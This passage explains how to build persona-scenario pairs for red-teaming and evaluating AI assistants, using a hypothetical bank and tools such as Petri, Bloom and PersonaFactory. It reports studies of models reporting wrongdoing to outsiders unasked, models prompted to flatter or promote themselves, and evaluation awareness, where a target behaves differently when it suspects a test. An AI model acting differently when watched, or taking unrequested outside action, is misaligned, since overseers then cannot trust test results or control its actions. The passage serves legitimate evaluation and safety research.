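Radharapu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a hypothetical writing assistant with users worldwide. The dimensions were dangerous activities (such as insurance fraud), formats (such as stand-up routines) and regions. They ran the third step several times for each activity, drawing formats and regions at random each time and giving the model some freedom to choose the ones that suited the activity. They skipped human review to show the full range of the output. Of the 3,269 requests generated, 41% contained one of the listed region names, compared with less than 3% in each of four public datasets. Those datasets were not designed for a global writing product, so the difference mainly shows the benefit of stating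 the dimensions in advance.

The researchers then read 120 of the requests and judged 92.5% to be useful for testing. The intended activity appeared in 99.2% and the region in 96.7%, but only 85.0% used a format sensibly. The model often ignored the format and wrote requests asking how to get away with the activity. How-to guides made up 5% of all requests, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. Balanced lists can still produce an unbalanced set of tests, so testers have to count what the finished scenarios contain.

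AART has no list of personas. Some of its requests mention who is asking, but the model made up those speakers while writing the requests. The bank could add its six personas as another list, although this would give the model one more element to combine and possibly drop.

### Writing one to suit the other

The bank's testers could start with the carer, instead of joining two finished lists, and ask why she would use the assistant. She might have noticed an unfamiliar payment from her father's account. The testers could also start with the request for another person's balance and ask who would make it, which might add a landlord or a suspicious employer to their personas. Researchers who tested the companion chatbot Replika wrote specific scenarios for each persona, and PersonaTeaming scores how well a persona fits a given attack.

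Scenarios written to suit a persona depend on what the writer associates with that type of person. A model may generate a scam for a retiree and a late payment for a business owner. If only the retiree meets a scammer, testers can't tell whether the assistant has trouble with retirees or with scams, and they won't find out how it responds to a student who is being scammed. Swapping the personas in a few of the finished pairs would help answer both questions.

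Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has a model create a persona to suit the scenario. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which can be a paragraph or less. An auditor model makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

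A running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a built-in seed describing a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it. The auditor tests whether the target will support the user's irrational or destructive plans. The auditor has to supply those plans, along with the user's age, job and manner of speaking, so two targets tested with the same seed may meet quite different people. Researchers who want to compare the targets need to put those details in the seed.

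Anthropic's first trial of Petri used 111 seeds on 14 models, which the company cautioned were too few to explore many unusual cases. With the release of the third version, Anthropic announced that it had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions on which the judge can score a transcript. It also has an optional filter for unrealistic messages.

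Anthropic's researchers also used Petri to test which parts of a scenario affect a model's behaviour. They placed the target in an invented organisation, gave it a routine task and hid evidence of wrongdoing among its files. Then they removed one element at a time and measured how strongly seven models tended to report the wrongdoing to others without being asked. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 out of 1 and GPT-5 about 0.25. Every model scored lowest or nearly lowest without permission to act on its own, with GPT-5 falling below 0.05. Making the organisation's leaders innocent lowered the scores by smaller and more varied amounts. A short description such as "an assistant finds evidence of fraud" doesn't specify whether the target has permission to act, so two testers using it could get very different results depending on whether they gave it.

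### Writing both together

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to invent both a person and a situation from a description of one behaviour that might appear there. Its four stages are understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. The later stages reuse the first stage's account of the behaviour to stay on the subject and to keep the models from refusing to write or run the tests. Each scenario includes the situation, user, system prompt and environment, along with an example of how the behaviour might appear. The conversation runs until the behaviour appears or the maximum length is reached. The judge also scores secondary qualities such as realism, and another model then reads the scores and summaries and reports on the whole set of tests.

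Bloom's diversity setting controls how many of its scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four slightly altered copies of each. Readers therefore need to know the setting to interpret a result from 50 tests.

To test whether Bloom can detect a behaviour, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual habits, such as flattering the user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, hid the relevant instruction from the judge, and repeated the experiment three times. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. These results and the 0.86 correlation between Bloom's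 best judge and human scorers are good evidence that Bloom can detect a pronounced tendency. But the habits came from direct instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well Bloom finds a failure that only a few unusual people would trigger.

The model that writes the scenarios strongly affects what they contain. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 scenarios each to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, whereas Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Adding two example questions, one from each side, made Claude's questions more partisan in both directions. A bank of pairs written entirely by one model would have the same problem, because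 the model's habits would determine how many ex-partners and students appeared in it.

The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. In one test, the altered target became more enthusiastic as the conversation went on. On the same scenarios, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did.

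Meridian Labs has since rebuilt Bloom on Petri's software. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, each scenario now describes:

- the setting and context
- what a successful test would look like
- why the scenario is relevant to the behaviour
- the target's system prompt

If the target can use tools, the scenario also defines one to five of them and includes instructions for the auditor on how to simulate their results. The scenario has no separate entry for the user, but testers who want a detailed persona can ask for one in the extra instructions they give the scenario writer.

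The new version can also vary one feature of a scenario and keep the rest. The two built-in variations are a trivial change, such as a different name for the user, and added emotional pressure. Testers can define others, such as presenting the user as a manager whose orders nobody should question. Five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests, counting the originals. This recovers some of the control lost in joint writing. The bank could have a model write a story about a carer who holds a power of attorney, then vary only whether she holds it. The conversations may still diverge after the opening, because the simulator responds to whatever the target says.

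All the scenarios are stored as readable text, and Meridian Labs recommends reviewing them before a test to remove unrealistic ones and add missing ones. At the bank, a reviewer could notice at this stage that eight of ten callers are elderly.

Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a worrying behaviour, then Bloom to measure how often it occurs. Bloom measures that frequency across scenarios it generates itself. If the assistant fails in 30% of them, the bank can compare that figure with another assistant's result under the same settings, but can't conclude that 30% of its customers will see the failure.

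### The three-tier persona vector

Some methods combine pairing rules. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal (2026) draw most of a persona independently of the scenario, then adjust the persona's emotions to suit the scenario. They argue that a one-line description such as "you are an angry customer" produces nearly the same conversation whatever the customer wants, so they replace it with a vector of 23 values in three tiers.

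| Tier | Dimensions | How the software sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics (6) | Jurisdiction, age bracket, channel, device, language proficiency, time available | Draws each one independently |
| Behavioural traits (12) | Cost sensitivity, patience, assertiveness, verbosity, politeness, domain knowledge, risk tolerance, compliance, trust in the platform, digital literacy, slang, emoji use | Adds random noise to the values in a named profile |
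| Emotional states (5) | Frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence, stress | Draws a starting value, then shifts it to suit the scenario |

Each demographic value adds a line to the simulator's instructions. For a customer in India, for example, the line mentions rupees and a local payment system. The values are drawn independently, so some personas are contradictory. The channel is a mobile app 30% of the time and the device is a desktop or laptop 45% of the time, so 13.5% of personas (0.30 × 0.45) use a mobile app on a desktop or laptop. NVIDIA's graphical model prevents such contradictions by making one attribute depend on another.

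**Behavioural traits.** The researchers wrote eight profiles, including tech-savvy, budget-conscious and error-prone. Each profile gives a base value bᵢ between 0 and 1 for every trait, and the persona's own value is

tᵢ = clip(bᵢ + εᵢ, 0, 1), where εᵢ ~ N(0, 0.08²).

The noise εᵢ comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, and "clip" moves any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. Values below 0.35 count as low, values of 0.70 or more as high and the rest as medium. The simulator receives a written instruction for each level rather than the number. High assertiveness, for instance, becomes a description of someone direct, demanding and perhaps blunt.

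Adding more noise reduces the number of near-duplicate opening messages but changes more of the persona's traits. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 12.4% of the opening messages were near-duplicates. With 0.15, only 0.4% were, but 31.8% of the traits ended up at a different level from the one in the profile, so a customer described as patient might lose their temper in the first message. With 0.08, 3.1% of the messages were near-duplicates and 14.7% of the traits changed level.

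**Emotional states.** The software draws a starting value uᵢ from a range set by the profile and adds a shift for the scenario:

eᵢ = clip(uᵢ + Δᵢ, 0, 1).

| Scenario | Frustration | Anxiety | Trust | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.20 | | −0.15 | |
| Escalation | +0.30 | | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Checkout | | +0.15 | | +0.10 |
| Dispute | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.20 | |
| Account issue | | +0.20 | | +0.15 |

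No scenario changes the fifth state, confidence. The emotional values also stay fixed for the whole conversation, so a customer's frustration setting doesn't rise when the assistant gives a third wrong answer.

Seven correlation rules then look for particular combinations of traits and add a sentence to the simulator's instructions when they find one.

| If the persona has | The simulator's instructions describe someone who |
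|---|---|
| Digital literacy ≥ 0.70 and domain knowledge ≥ 0.70 | Asks technical, specific questions |
| Cost sensitivity ≥ 0.70 and patience ≥ 0.60 | Compares options carefully |
| Risk tolerance ≤ 0.30 and compliance ≥ 0.70 | Follows procedures precisely |
| Patience ≤ 0.40 and assertiveness ≥ 0.60 | Escalates quickly when blocked |
| Verbosity ≥ 0.70 and politeness ≥ 0.70 | Explains the context before asking |
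| Digital literacy ≤ 0.30 and trust in the platform ≤ 0.50 | Double-checks every step |
| Slang ≥ 0.70 and emoji use ≥ 0.70 | Writes casually, in shorter turns |

The rules run after the draw and leave the values unchanged, so despite their name they don't make any two traits occur together more often. The correlations come from the profiles, where the researchers set related traits together. The tech-savvy profile, for example, has 0.95 for digital literacy and 0.85 for domain knowledge. Anyone can read and edit the profiles and rules, which is why Khedar and colleagues prefer them to correlations learned from data. But none of the rules covers demographics, so they can't catch the mobile app on a desktop.

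The software chooses how the customer phrases the first message separately from the persona. A simple query has 3 to 8 words, and a complex one has 15 to 30. A vague query avoids the usual terms for the problem, so the assistant has to ask what is wrong.

Multiplying the options gives the number of different instructions the simulator could receive:

11,520 demographic combinations × 3¹² trait levels × 3⁵ emotional levels × 4 kinds of query ≈ 5.95 trillion.

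Khedar and colleagues point out that the profiles and rules exclude many of the possible configurations. Only 14.7% of traits change level, so a persona differs from its profile in fewer than two of its 12 traits on average, and most personas are close variants of eight characters. The researchers evaluated 64,698 conversations, or one for every 92 million configurations. The total number of configurations therefore gives little indication of how much of the range they tested.

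The personas affected the results. In the largest group of conversations, which covered 312 scenarios, a judge model decided whether the assistant had achieved the customer's goal. The success rate ranged from 51.2% for budget-conscious customers to 67.0% for a cooperative, well-informed profile called tier-1. This rate measures service quality rather than safety, but a red-teamer could use the same design to count harmful failures.

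The evidence for the emotional shifts is weaker. Khedar and colleagues compared one profile, the power user, in disputes and at checkout. In disputes, the power user questioned or rejected the assistant's responses in 23% more turns, and the conversations were 1.4 turns longer. Khedar and colleagues attribute the difference to the shifts, but a customer has more to argue about in a dispute than at checkout anyway. Running the same disputes without the shifts would separate the two explanations. Similarly, the Curious profile's scenarios were harder than ordinary bookings, so its scores reflect both the profile and the scenarios.

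### Why the combination matters

Khedar and colleagues also measured how often the assistant achieved the customer's goal for three customer profiles and four kinds of query. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gap in percentage points between tech-savvy and error-prone customers.

| Kind of query | Tech-savvy | Budget-conscious | Error-prone | Gap, tech-savvy minus error-prone |
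|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 10.9 |
| Medium | 68.3% | 53.7% | 56.8% | 11.5 |
| Complex | 61.5% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 12.6 |
| Vague | 54.8% | 39.1% | 36.5% | 18.3 |

They conclude that the two effects add up, with a roughly constant gap between tech-savvy and error-prone customers. But in their figures, the gap grows at every step and is more than 1.5 times as large for vague queries as for simple ones. They also report a loss of 15 to 18 points for every profile when going from simple to vague queries, but the actual losses are 17.3 points for tech-savvy customers, 19.3 for budget-conscious ones and 24.7 for error-prone ones.

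If the effects did add up, error-prone customers would lose the same 17.3 points as tech-savvy ones and succeed with 43.9% of their vague queries. They actually succeed with 36.5%, which is 7.4 points lower. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The interaction remains when we compare odds instead of percentages, since the tech-savvy customers' odds of success are 1.6 times those of the error-prone ones for simple queries and 2.1 times for vague ones.

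Chance could account for some of this. The researchers give no margins of error for these rates and don't say how many conversations each rate is based on. With 1,000 independent conversations per rate, the 7.4 points would have a standard error of about 3, which would make the interaction fairly convincing. With 100, the standard error would be almost 10, and the table would be poor evidence for or against an interaction.

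For testers, the answer determines how many pairs they need to run. The failure rate for persona p in scenario s can be written as

failure rate = m + aₚ + bₛ + cₚₛ,

where m is the overall average, aₚ is the effect of the persona, bₛ is the effect of the scenario and cₚₛ is whatever is particular to that pair. If every cₚₛ were zero, the bank could test all six personas in one standard scenario and one standard persona in the other four. Those ten pairs would be enough to predict the other 20.

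Suppose instead that the assistant always fails when the ex-partner asks for the account holder's balance, because he can answer the security question, and never fails with any other pair. If the testers choose the retiree as the standard persona and the locked-out app as the standard scenario, none of their ten pairs will include this one, and they will record no failures. Even if they ran all 30 pairs, the averages would understate the problem. The failure rate would average 20% across the ex-partner's five scenarios and 17% across the six personas requesting the balance. Adding the two effects to the overall average of 3% predicts a failure rate of 33% for a pair on which the assistant always fails.

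## When a pairing is plausible

One of the bank's 30 pairs puts the retiree who banks only by phone call in the scenario about being locked out of the mobile app. The test is wasted if no such customer could be in that situation. But some pairs that look just as odd describe real customers, so testers need a definition of plausibility that doesn't rest on first impressions.

### Joint probability

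Plausibility is how likely it is that such a person would be in such a situation. For a persona p and a scenario s, the joint probability is

P(p, s) = P(p) × P(s | p).

P(p) is the share of contacts with the bank that come from people like p, and P(s | p) is the share of those people's contacts that concern s. Drawing the persona and scenario independently replaces P(s | p) with P(s), the share of everyone's contacts that concern s.

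Suppose 20% of the bank's customers never use the app but contact the bank as often as everyone else, and 15% of all contacts concern app lockouts.

| Customer and reason for contact | Independent draws | Real contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the app, app lockout | 3% | 0% |
| Never uses the app, other reason | 17% | 20% |
| Uses the app, app lockout | 12% | 15% |
| Uses the app, other reason | 68% | 65% |

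If the testers draw 1,000 pairs independently, about 30 will be impossible. The other three rows will also be wrong by 3 percentage points each. App users make all the real lockout contacts, so lockouts are 18.75% of app users' contacts (15/80), but only 15% when pairs are drawn independently. Deleting the 30 impossible pairs doesn't correct the proportions, because it leaves 120 lockouts among 970 pairs, or 12.4%, compared with 15% of all real contacts.

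The joint probability is low for every rare persona, even in the situation where such people most often turn up. Dividing it by the probability under independence shows how well the persona and the scenario match:

lift = P(p, s) / (P(p) × P(s)) = P(s | p) / P(s).

Lift is 0 for an impossible pair, 1 when the persona and the scenario are unrelated, and above 1 when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose scam victims make 0.5% of contacts, and large transfers are the subject of 10% of all contacts but 60% of scam victims' contacts. Pairing a scam victim with a large transfer then has a lift of 6 but a joint probability of only 0.3%, so a filter that removed every pair with a joint probability below 1% would remove it.

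The bank can estimate these shares for ordinary customers from its contact records. It will know much less about attackers, who hide their identity. A pair that never appears in the records may be rare rather than implausible.

### Contradictory, rare and unstereotypical pairs

A pair can seem odd for three different reasons.

| Kind of pair | Why it seems odd | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The persona and the scenario can't both be true | A customer with no app is locked out of her own app |
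| Rare | Both can be true but seldom are | A scam victim makes a large transfer |
| Unstereotypical | It goes against expectations, however common it is | A retiree asks detailed questions about encryption |

Testers can reject a contradictory pair by logic, but they need data to learn whether an unstereotypical pair is rare. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used an American survey to identify the ten beliefs most strongly associated with liberals and the ten most strongly associated with conservatives. Of the people who called themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% held at least one belief from the other side's ten. A persona set without such people would leave out almost half of this population.

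Some cases are harder to classify. An elderly security expert goes against stereotype, but her age doesn't contradict her expertise, since someone who worked in computer security at 35 in 1990 is 71 in 2026.

Paglieri and colleagues' judging models rejected only a few personas, including the medical student with a hedge-fund manager's financial skills. This short description leaves out the details that determine whether such a person could exist. A 22-year-old who went straight from school to medicine has had no time to learn fund management, but a 36-year-old who left a fund to become a doctor has. Medical students with that background are rare, but a bank might well want to test with one.

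A phone-only customer may contact the bank about an app lockout if his carer uses the app for him and gets locked out. The zero in the table of contacts is therefore correct only if "app lockout" means that the customer is locked out of an app he uses himself. Short descriptions often omit this kind of detail, and a reviewer who assumes the usual case will wrongly see a contradiction.

### Coherence, fit and realism

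Coherence depends only on the persona. NVIDIA's three-year-old surgeon is incoherent in any scenario because P(p) is zero. The retiree who banks only by phone is coherent, and the problem arises only when testers pair him with the lockout.

Fit is how useful a persona is for a given attack. An account holder's ex-partner fits a false claim of authority very well because he can answer the security question, but ex-partners make up a tiny share of the bank's contacts. A student disputing a charge is far more common but much less useful for trying to obtain someone else's balance.

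Realism describes the resulting conversation. The hurried business owner might plausibly dispute a charge, but if the simulator has him write three polished paragraphs about it, the test will not resemble real use, however well the pair was chosen.

### Drawing attributes before writing prose

One way to get plausible personas is to decide who they are before a language model writes about them. NVIDIA and DeepPersona already do this for basic facts such as age and occupation. Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Tag-First*, do it for every attribute:

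1. Testers list the attributes they want, with a probability for each value.
2. Software draws a value for each attribute. The results are tags, such as "age: 22", "job title: research assistant" and "first hobby: sailing".
3. A language model looks for contradictions and "highly improbable combinations" among the tags, and the software discards any persona that has one.
4. A language model turns the remaining tags into a description, adding nothing else.
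5. A language model checks whether the description states, implies or omits each tag. The software discards the persona if the description states or implies fewer than 90% of them.

The testers know which attributes each persona was given, so they can compare how the target treated personas with different attributes. The method also prevents the model from making most of the nurses women when it chooses the attributes.

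The third step, however, reintroduces the model's expectations. Suppose the bank draws 1,000 personas, of whom 30% are over 70, and 10% of each age group are security experts, which gives 30 experts over 70. If the model filters out 20 of them as improbable and removes no other personas, the share of experts among the over-70s falls from 10% to 3.6%. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues do not report how many personas this check removed, so it is unclear how closely their final set of 1,000 follows the stated probabilities.

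Stereotypes can also return in the fourth step. The researchers counted the adjectives in the finished descriptions. "Dynamic" appeared 297 times for women and 151 for men, and "resilient" 110 times for women and 45 for men. They call the bias marginal because no adjective's share of the total differed by much more than two percentage points between women and men. But a simulator may still play women differently if their descriptions include "resilient" more than twice as often.

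Testers can extend the method to pairs by treating the scenario as one more tag, with probabilities that depend on the persona. At the bank, app users would get the lockout scenario 18.75% of the time and everyone else would never get it, which reproduces the real contacts. The drawback is that testers must supply many probabilities. With six personas and five scenarios, they need four for each persona, or 24 in total, since each persona's five must add up to 1.

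### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that forbids a combination, such as "no app lockout for a customer without app access". It takes little compute to apply, gives the same result every time and removes only the combinations its author specified. Khedar and colleagues' correlation rules, by contrast, do not rule out any combinations.

Testers also have to decide what to redraw when a pair breaks a rule. If the bank redraws both the persona and the scenario, customers who never use the app fall from 20% of the set to 17.5%. If it keeps the persona and redraws only the scenario, those customers stay at 20%, but lockout scenarios fall from 15% to 12%. Testers can avoid both errors by using conditional probabilities to draw the pairs.

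The number of possible clashes rises quickly with the number of attributes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and physical appearance. They screened the combinations by hand for completeness and internal consistency and excluded 856 (43%).

Twenty-six attributes form 325 pairs. If every exclusion came from a clash between two attributes and the clashes were independent, a clash rate of 0.17% per pair would exclude 43% of the personas. The true rate is probably lower, because some personas were excluded for incompleteness. Even so, nobody is likely to foresee every clash among 26 attributes, so many developers use a language model as the judge.

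### Checking finished personas with a judge

*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of writing life stories for personas. In Anthology, an earlier method, a model invents them freely. In Synthia, a model writes each one from the posts of a real user of the social network Bluesky, so most of the facts already belong together in someone's life. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the judge and listed passages within each persona that contradicted each other. The last column in this table is derived from the two before it.

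| Persona set | Personas with a contradiction | Contradictions per persona | Average length in words | Contradictions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | 63% | 0.959 | 377 | 2.5 |
| Synthia | 18% | 0.221 | 311 | 0.7 |
| Written by people | 4% | 0.047 | 33 | 1.4 |

Synthia's personas had far fewer contradictions than Anthology's at a similar length, which is good evidence for basing personas on real people. The comparison with human-written personas is less clear. Those were about a tenth as long, so they had fewer statements that could conflict, but they contained about twice as many contradictions per word as Synthia's.

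The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, but this was better than the other two candidates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (61%) and GPT-4.1 (56%). One Anthology persona described *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins*, released 30 years apart, as coming out around the same time, but this mistake would hardly affect a conversation about a bank transfer. An example from Synthia describes someone born into a wealthy family who wants to help his immigrant parents with living expenses. This is not a contradiction, because the family could have lost its money.

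Removing most of the contradictions also closed little of the gap between the personas' survey answers and real people's. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had models answer two national surveys as the personas, then measured the distance between the simulated and real answers. On one survey, the average distance was 0.35 for both Synthia and Anthology. On the other, it was 0.38 for Synthia and 0.43 for Anthology. The human benchmark was below 0.1 on both surveys. The researchers largely credit Synthia's gains to its consistency.

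*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses a judge on a much larger scale. Three openly available models wrote personas from a grid of 177 countries and 575 occupations. In early versions, the most common jobs for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer, so the researchers began drawing occupations independently of region. A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored each persona on internal coherence, the plausibility of the job in that place, believability as a chatbot user, stereotyping and realism.

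| Stage | Personas left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 795,743 | |
| Judge | 760,102 | 35,641 |
| Diversity filter | 743,010 | 17,092 |

About a third of the removals had nothing to do with plausibility, because they came from the diversity filter, which removed near-duplicates and trimmed overfilled categories. Personas failed the judge's check for coherence (96.3% passed) more often than its check for the plausibility of job and place (99.3% passed).

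A high pass rate can come from good personas or a lenient judge. When three models judged Paglieri and colleagues' personas, GPT 5.4 Mini rejected almost nine times as many as Gemini 3 Flash.

Before the final verdict, PersonaFactory also repairs some personas by raising digital fluency that is "implausibly low" for a technical job and rewriting job titles that don't suit the person's age. The finished collection is younger, better educated and more digitally fluent than a representative population, and only 7.9% of its personas have low digital fluency. Doan and colleagues do not separate the effects of generation, repair and filtering, so the judge may not be responsible for these differences. A bank that drew personas from this collection would get few people like its phone-only retiree.

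PersonaFactory then matches personas to existing chatbot conversations and rewrites the user's messages in the persona's style. Its stricter mode requires the persona to speak the language of the conversation. If no persona qualifies, the software leaves the message unchanged. Among those that qualify, it looks first for a match in location and then for the persona closest in meaning to the message. This produces sensible pairs, but it tends to give each persona the questions one would expect from them.

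### Adding a detail that explains an odd pair

PersonaFactory's repair turns an unusual persona into a more ordinary one. Testers who want to keep the unusual feature can add a fact that explains it instead:

1. Ask a language model for one fact that would allow both the persona and the scenario to be true.
2. Check the fact against the hard constraints.
3. Add it to the instructions for both the simulator and the judge.
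4. Record the result as a new pair.

For the retiree, the fact might be that his niece manages the account through the app, with his permission, and has been locked out. The last step matters because the assistant now has to decide how much to tell him about someone else's access, which the original lockout scenario didn't test.

Adding an explanation to a persona-scenario pair can make it easier to believe, but not more probable. For example, phone-only customers whose niece is locked out are a subset of phone-only customers with any kind of lockout, so the more detailed pair can't be more common. Judging the more detailed pair to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. A judge that scores how believable a pair sounds may make this error and score the rarer pair higher.

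### What models do with incongruous personas

A pair that passes the checks may still lose its unusual feature when a model acts it out. Liu and colleagues studied this in 2024 with what they call incongruous personas, in which one trait makes another less likely according to survey data, so the combination has a lift below 1. Their example is a liberal who supports higher military spending.

One study combined six demographic labels with 60 stances on politics, race and gender to create personas, and asked seven models to write statements as each one. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite. GPT-4's labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,200 statements.

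| Subject | Correct stance, congruous personas | Correct stance, incongruous personas | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 |

The average gap was 9.7 points. When the models failed, they often gave the stance typical of the demographic group instead of the opposite stance they were told to take. GPT-3.5, the strongest of the seven, was right every time for congruous political personas and 83.5% of the time for incongruous ones. It showed almost no gap on race or gender.

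Those models, which also included versions of Llama 2 and Tulu 2, are now several generations old. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) revisited the problem in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 3. They gave each model the backstory of a real survey respondent and asked it to predict that person's answers. With prompting alone, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time. On politics, all three scored 13.8%, which suggests they gave the same default answers regardless of persona.

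Chu and colleagues then trained small add-on components to keep the model's internal representation of the persona close to the respondent's real answers. Average accuracy rose to between 38% and 41%. Llama's accuracy reached 48.4% on politics but fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on religion. These figures combine typical and atypical answers, so they don't show whether the gap Liu and colleagues measured has narrowed.

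Stronger models have trouble with similar people. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested whether frontier models could predict users' privacy decisions. For the hardest group, information about the users' privacy attitudes and past experience with AI improved the predictions by only 1.07%. The researchers describe the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do as a fundamental challenge. At the bank, an example could be a customer who insists he would never share a security code and then reads one out to a caller who sounds official. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found that models could not reconcile conflicting clues from a respondent's sex and education.

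A tester who includes an unusual pair should therefore check in the transcript that the simulator kept the unusual feature. Otherwise the tester may count the run as a test with an elderly security expert when the simulator played a confused pensioner.

### How strict a filter should be

Contradictory pairs make test results hard to interpret. A simulator playing a customer locked out of an app she doesn't have must invent a way around the contradiction, and two runs may invent different ones. If the assistant fails, the testers can't tell which situation caused the failure, and the bank's engineers have good reason to ignore the report. Xiao and colleagues' 43% figure suggests that such pairs can take up much of the testing budget when personas have many attributes.

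These problems justify removing contradictions. But many filters also remove combinations that a model rates as improbable, and models' estimates of which traits occur together can be badly wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with those in a long-running American survey. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% among the simulated respondents. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60% to 69%. A model that judged personas by the same correlations would wrongly reject many whose opinions don't fit the stereotype for their politics.

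That experiment tested models as respondents, which differs slightly from a judge's task of predicting what a kind of person is like. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that task. People who predicted a group's responses moderately exaggerated the group's real tendencies. The models' predictions bore little relation to the real responses, and stereotyping remained significant even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on participants' answers.

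The exaggeration doesn't always occur. When Xiao and colleagues had eight models judge moral dilemmas as different personas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The bank's judge may not be biased about every kind of customer, but the bank needs to check the kinds it cares about.

The right threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a pair could really occur, v the value of testing a possible pair and c the cost of running and reviewing one test. Running the test is worthwhile if

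q × v > c, or equivalently q > c / v.

If a useful test is worth 20 times what it costs, the bank should include any pair with more than a 5% chance of being possible. A stricter threshold makes sense when tests are expensive, such as when people read every transcript. Tests of rare users have a higher v because few other tests reach them, so the threshold should be lower for the pairs that a model-based filter is most likely to reject. Ranking pairs by plausibility would exclude more of these useful pairs, since Paglieri and colleagues' blandest personas scored highest on one product and found the fewest problems with it.

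Removing contradictory pairings could also remove realistic attacks, because attackers lie. The ex-partner could pretend to be the retiree and report being locked out of an app that the retiree has never used. Someone could attempt this attack even though the story can't be true, and the bank would want to know whether its assistant checks that the account has app access. Plausibility rules should therefore apply to the person who is actually typing, not to that person's claims.

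Testers can deliberately include unusual personas instead of filtering them out. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used 72 personas that a model wrote to be stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral for a given occupation. Testers can compare the target's failures across these three groups. The labels depend on which traits the model associates with each occupation, so survey data like those Liu and colleagues used are a better basis for them where such data exist.

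The bank could reasonably remove pairs that contradict written rules and store the judge's score as a label, without deleting any pairs because of it. Phone staff can then check the lowest-scoring pairs. If they read a random 50 of 200 low-scoring pairs and 10 match customers they have dealt with, a filter at that score would have removed about 40 pairs that occur in practice. The true number is probably higher, since the staff haven't met every customer.

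## Whether the test looks real to the target

A carer asking about an unfamiliar payment from her father's account is a plausible persona-scenario pair, but the conversation may still look artificial. The invented account might contain only round sums, and the system prompt might include a claim that nobody reviews the chats. Such details make the test easier to tell from real use and can lead to evaluation awareness, where the target recognizes that it is being tested.

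Evaluation awareness, the target's suspicion that it is being tested, weakens a result because the target may treat a real customer differently. If the bank's assistant asks the carer for proof of authority only because it suspects a test, the testers record a pass even though the assistant would skip that check on a real account. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 put this awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models.

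Testers can search the target's messages and reasoning for any mention of a test, or they can ask a model to tell tests from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a lower bound on awareness, since a target can suspect a test without saying so. Asking directly is probably closer to an upper bound, because a model may spot differences it wouldn't have looked for unprompted.

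### Cues from the task and cues from the simulation

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) divides the cues that can make a target suspicious into task-driven cues, which come from what the target has to do, and environment-driven cues, which come from how the testers stage the task. The bank's tests could contain both.

| What the assistant sees | Kind of cue | Can the testers remove it? |
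|---|---|---|
| A caller wants someone else's balance | Task | Only by testing something else |
| A customer is moving her savings on a stranger's instructions | Task | Only by testing something else |
| Every payment in the account is a round sum | Environment | Yes |
| The account lookup gives two different balances | Environment | Yes |
| A panicking customer writes flawless paragraphs | Environment | Yes |

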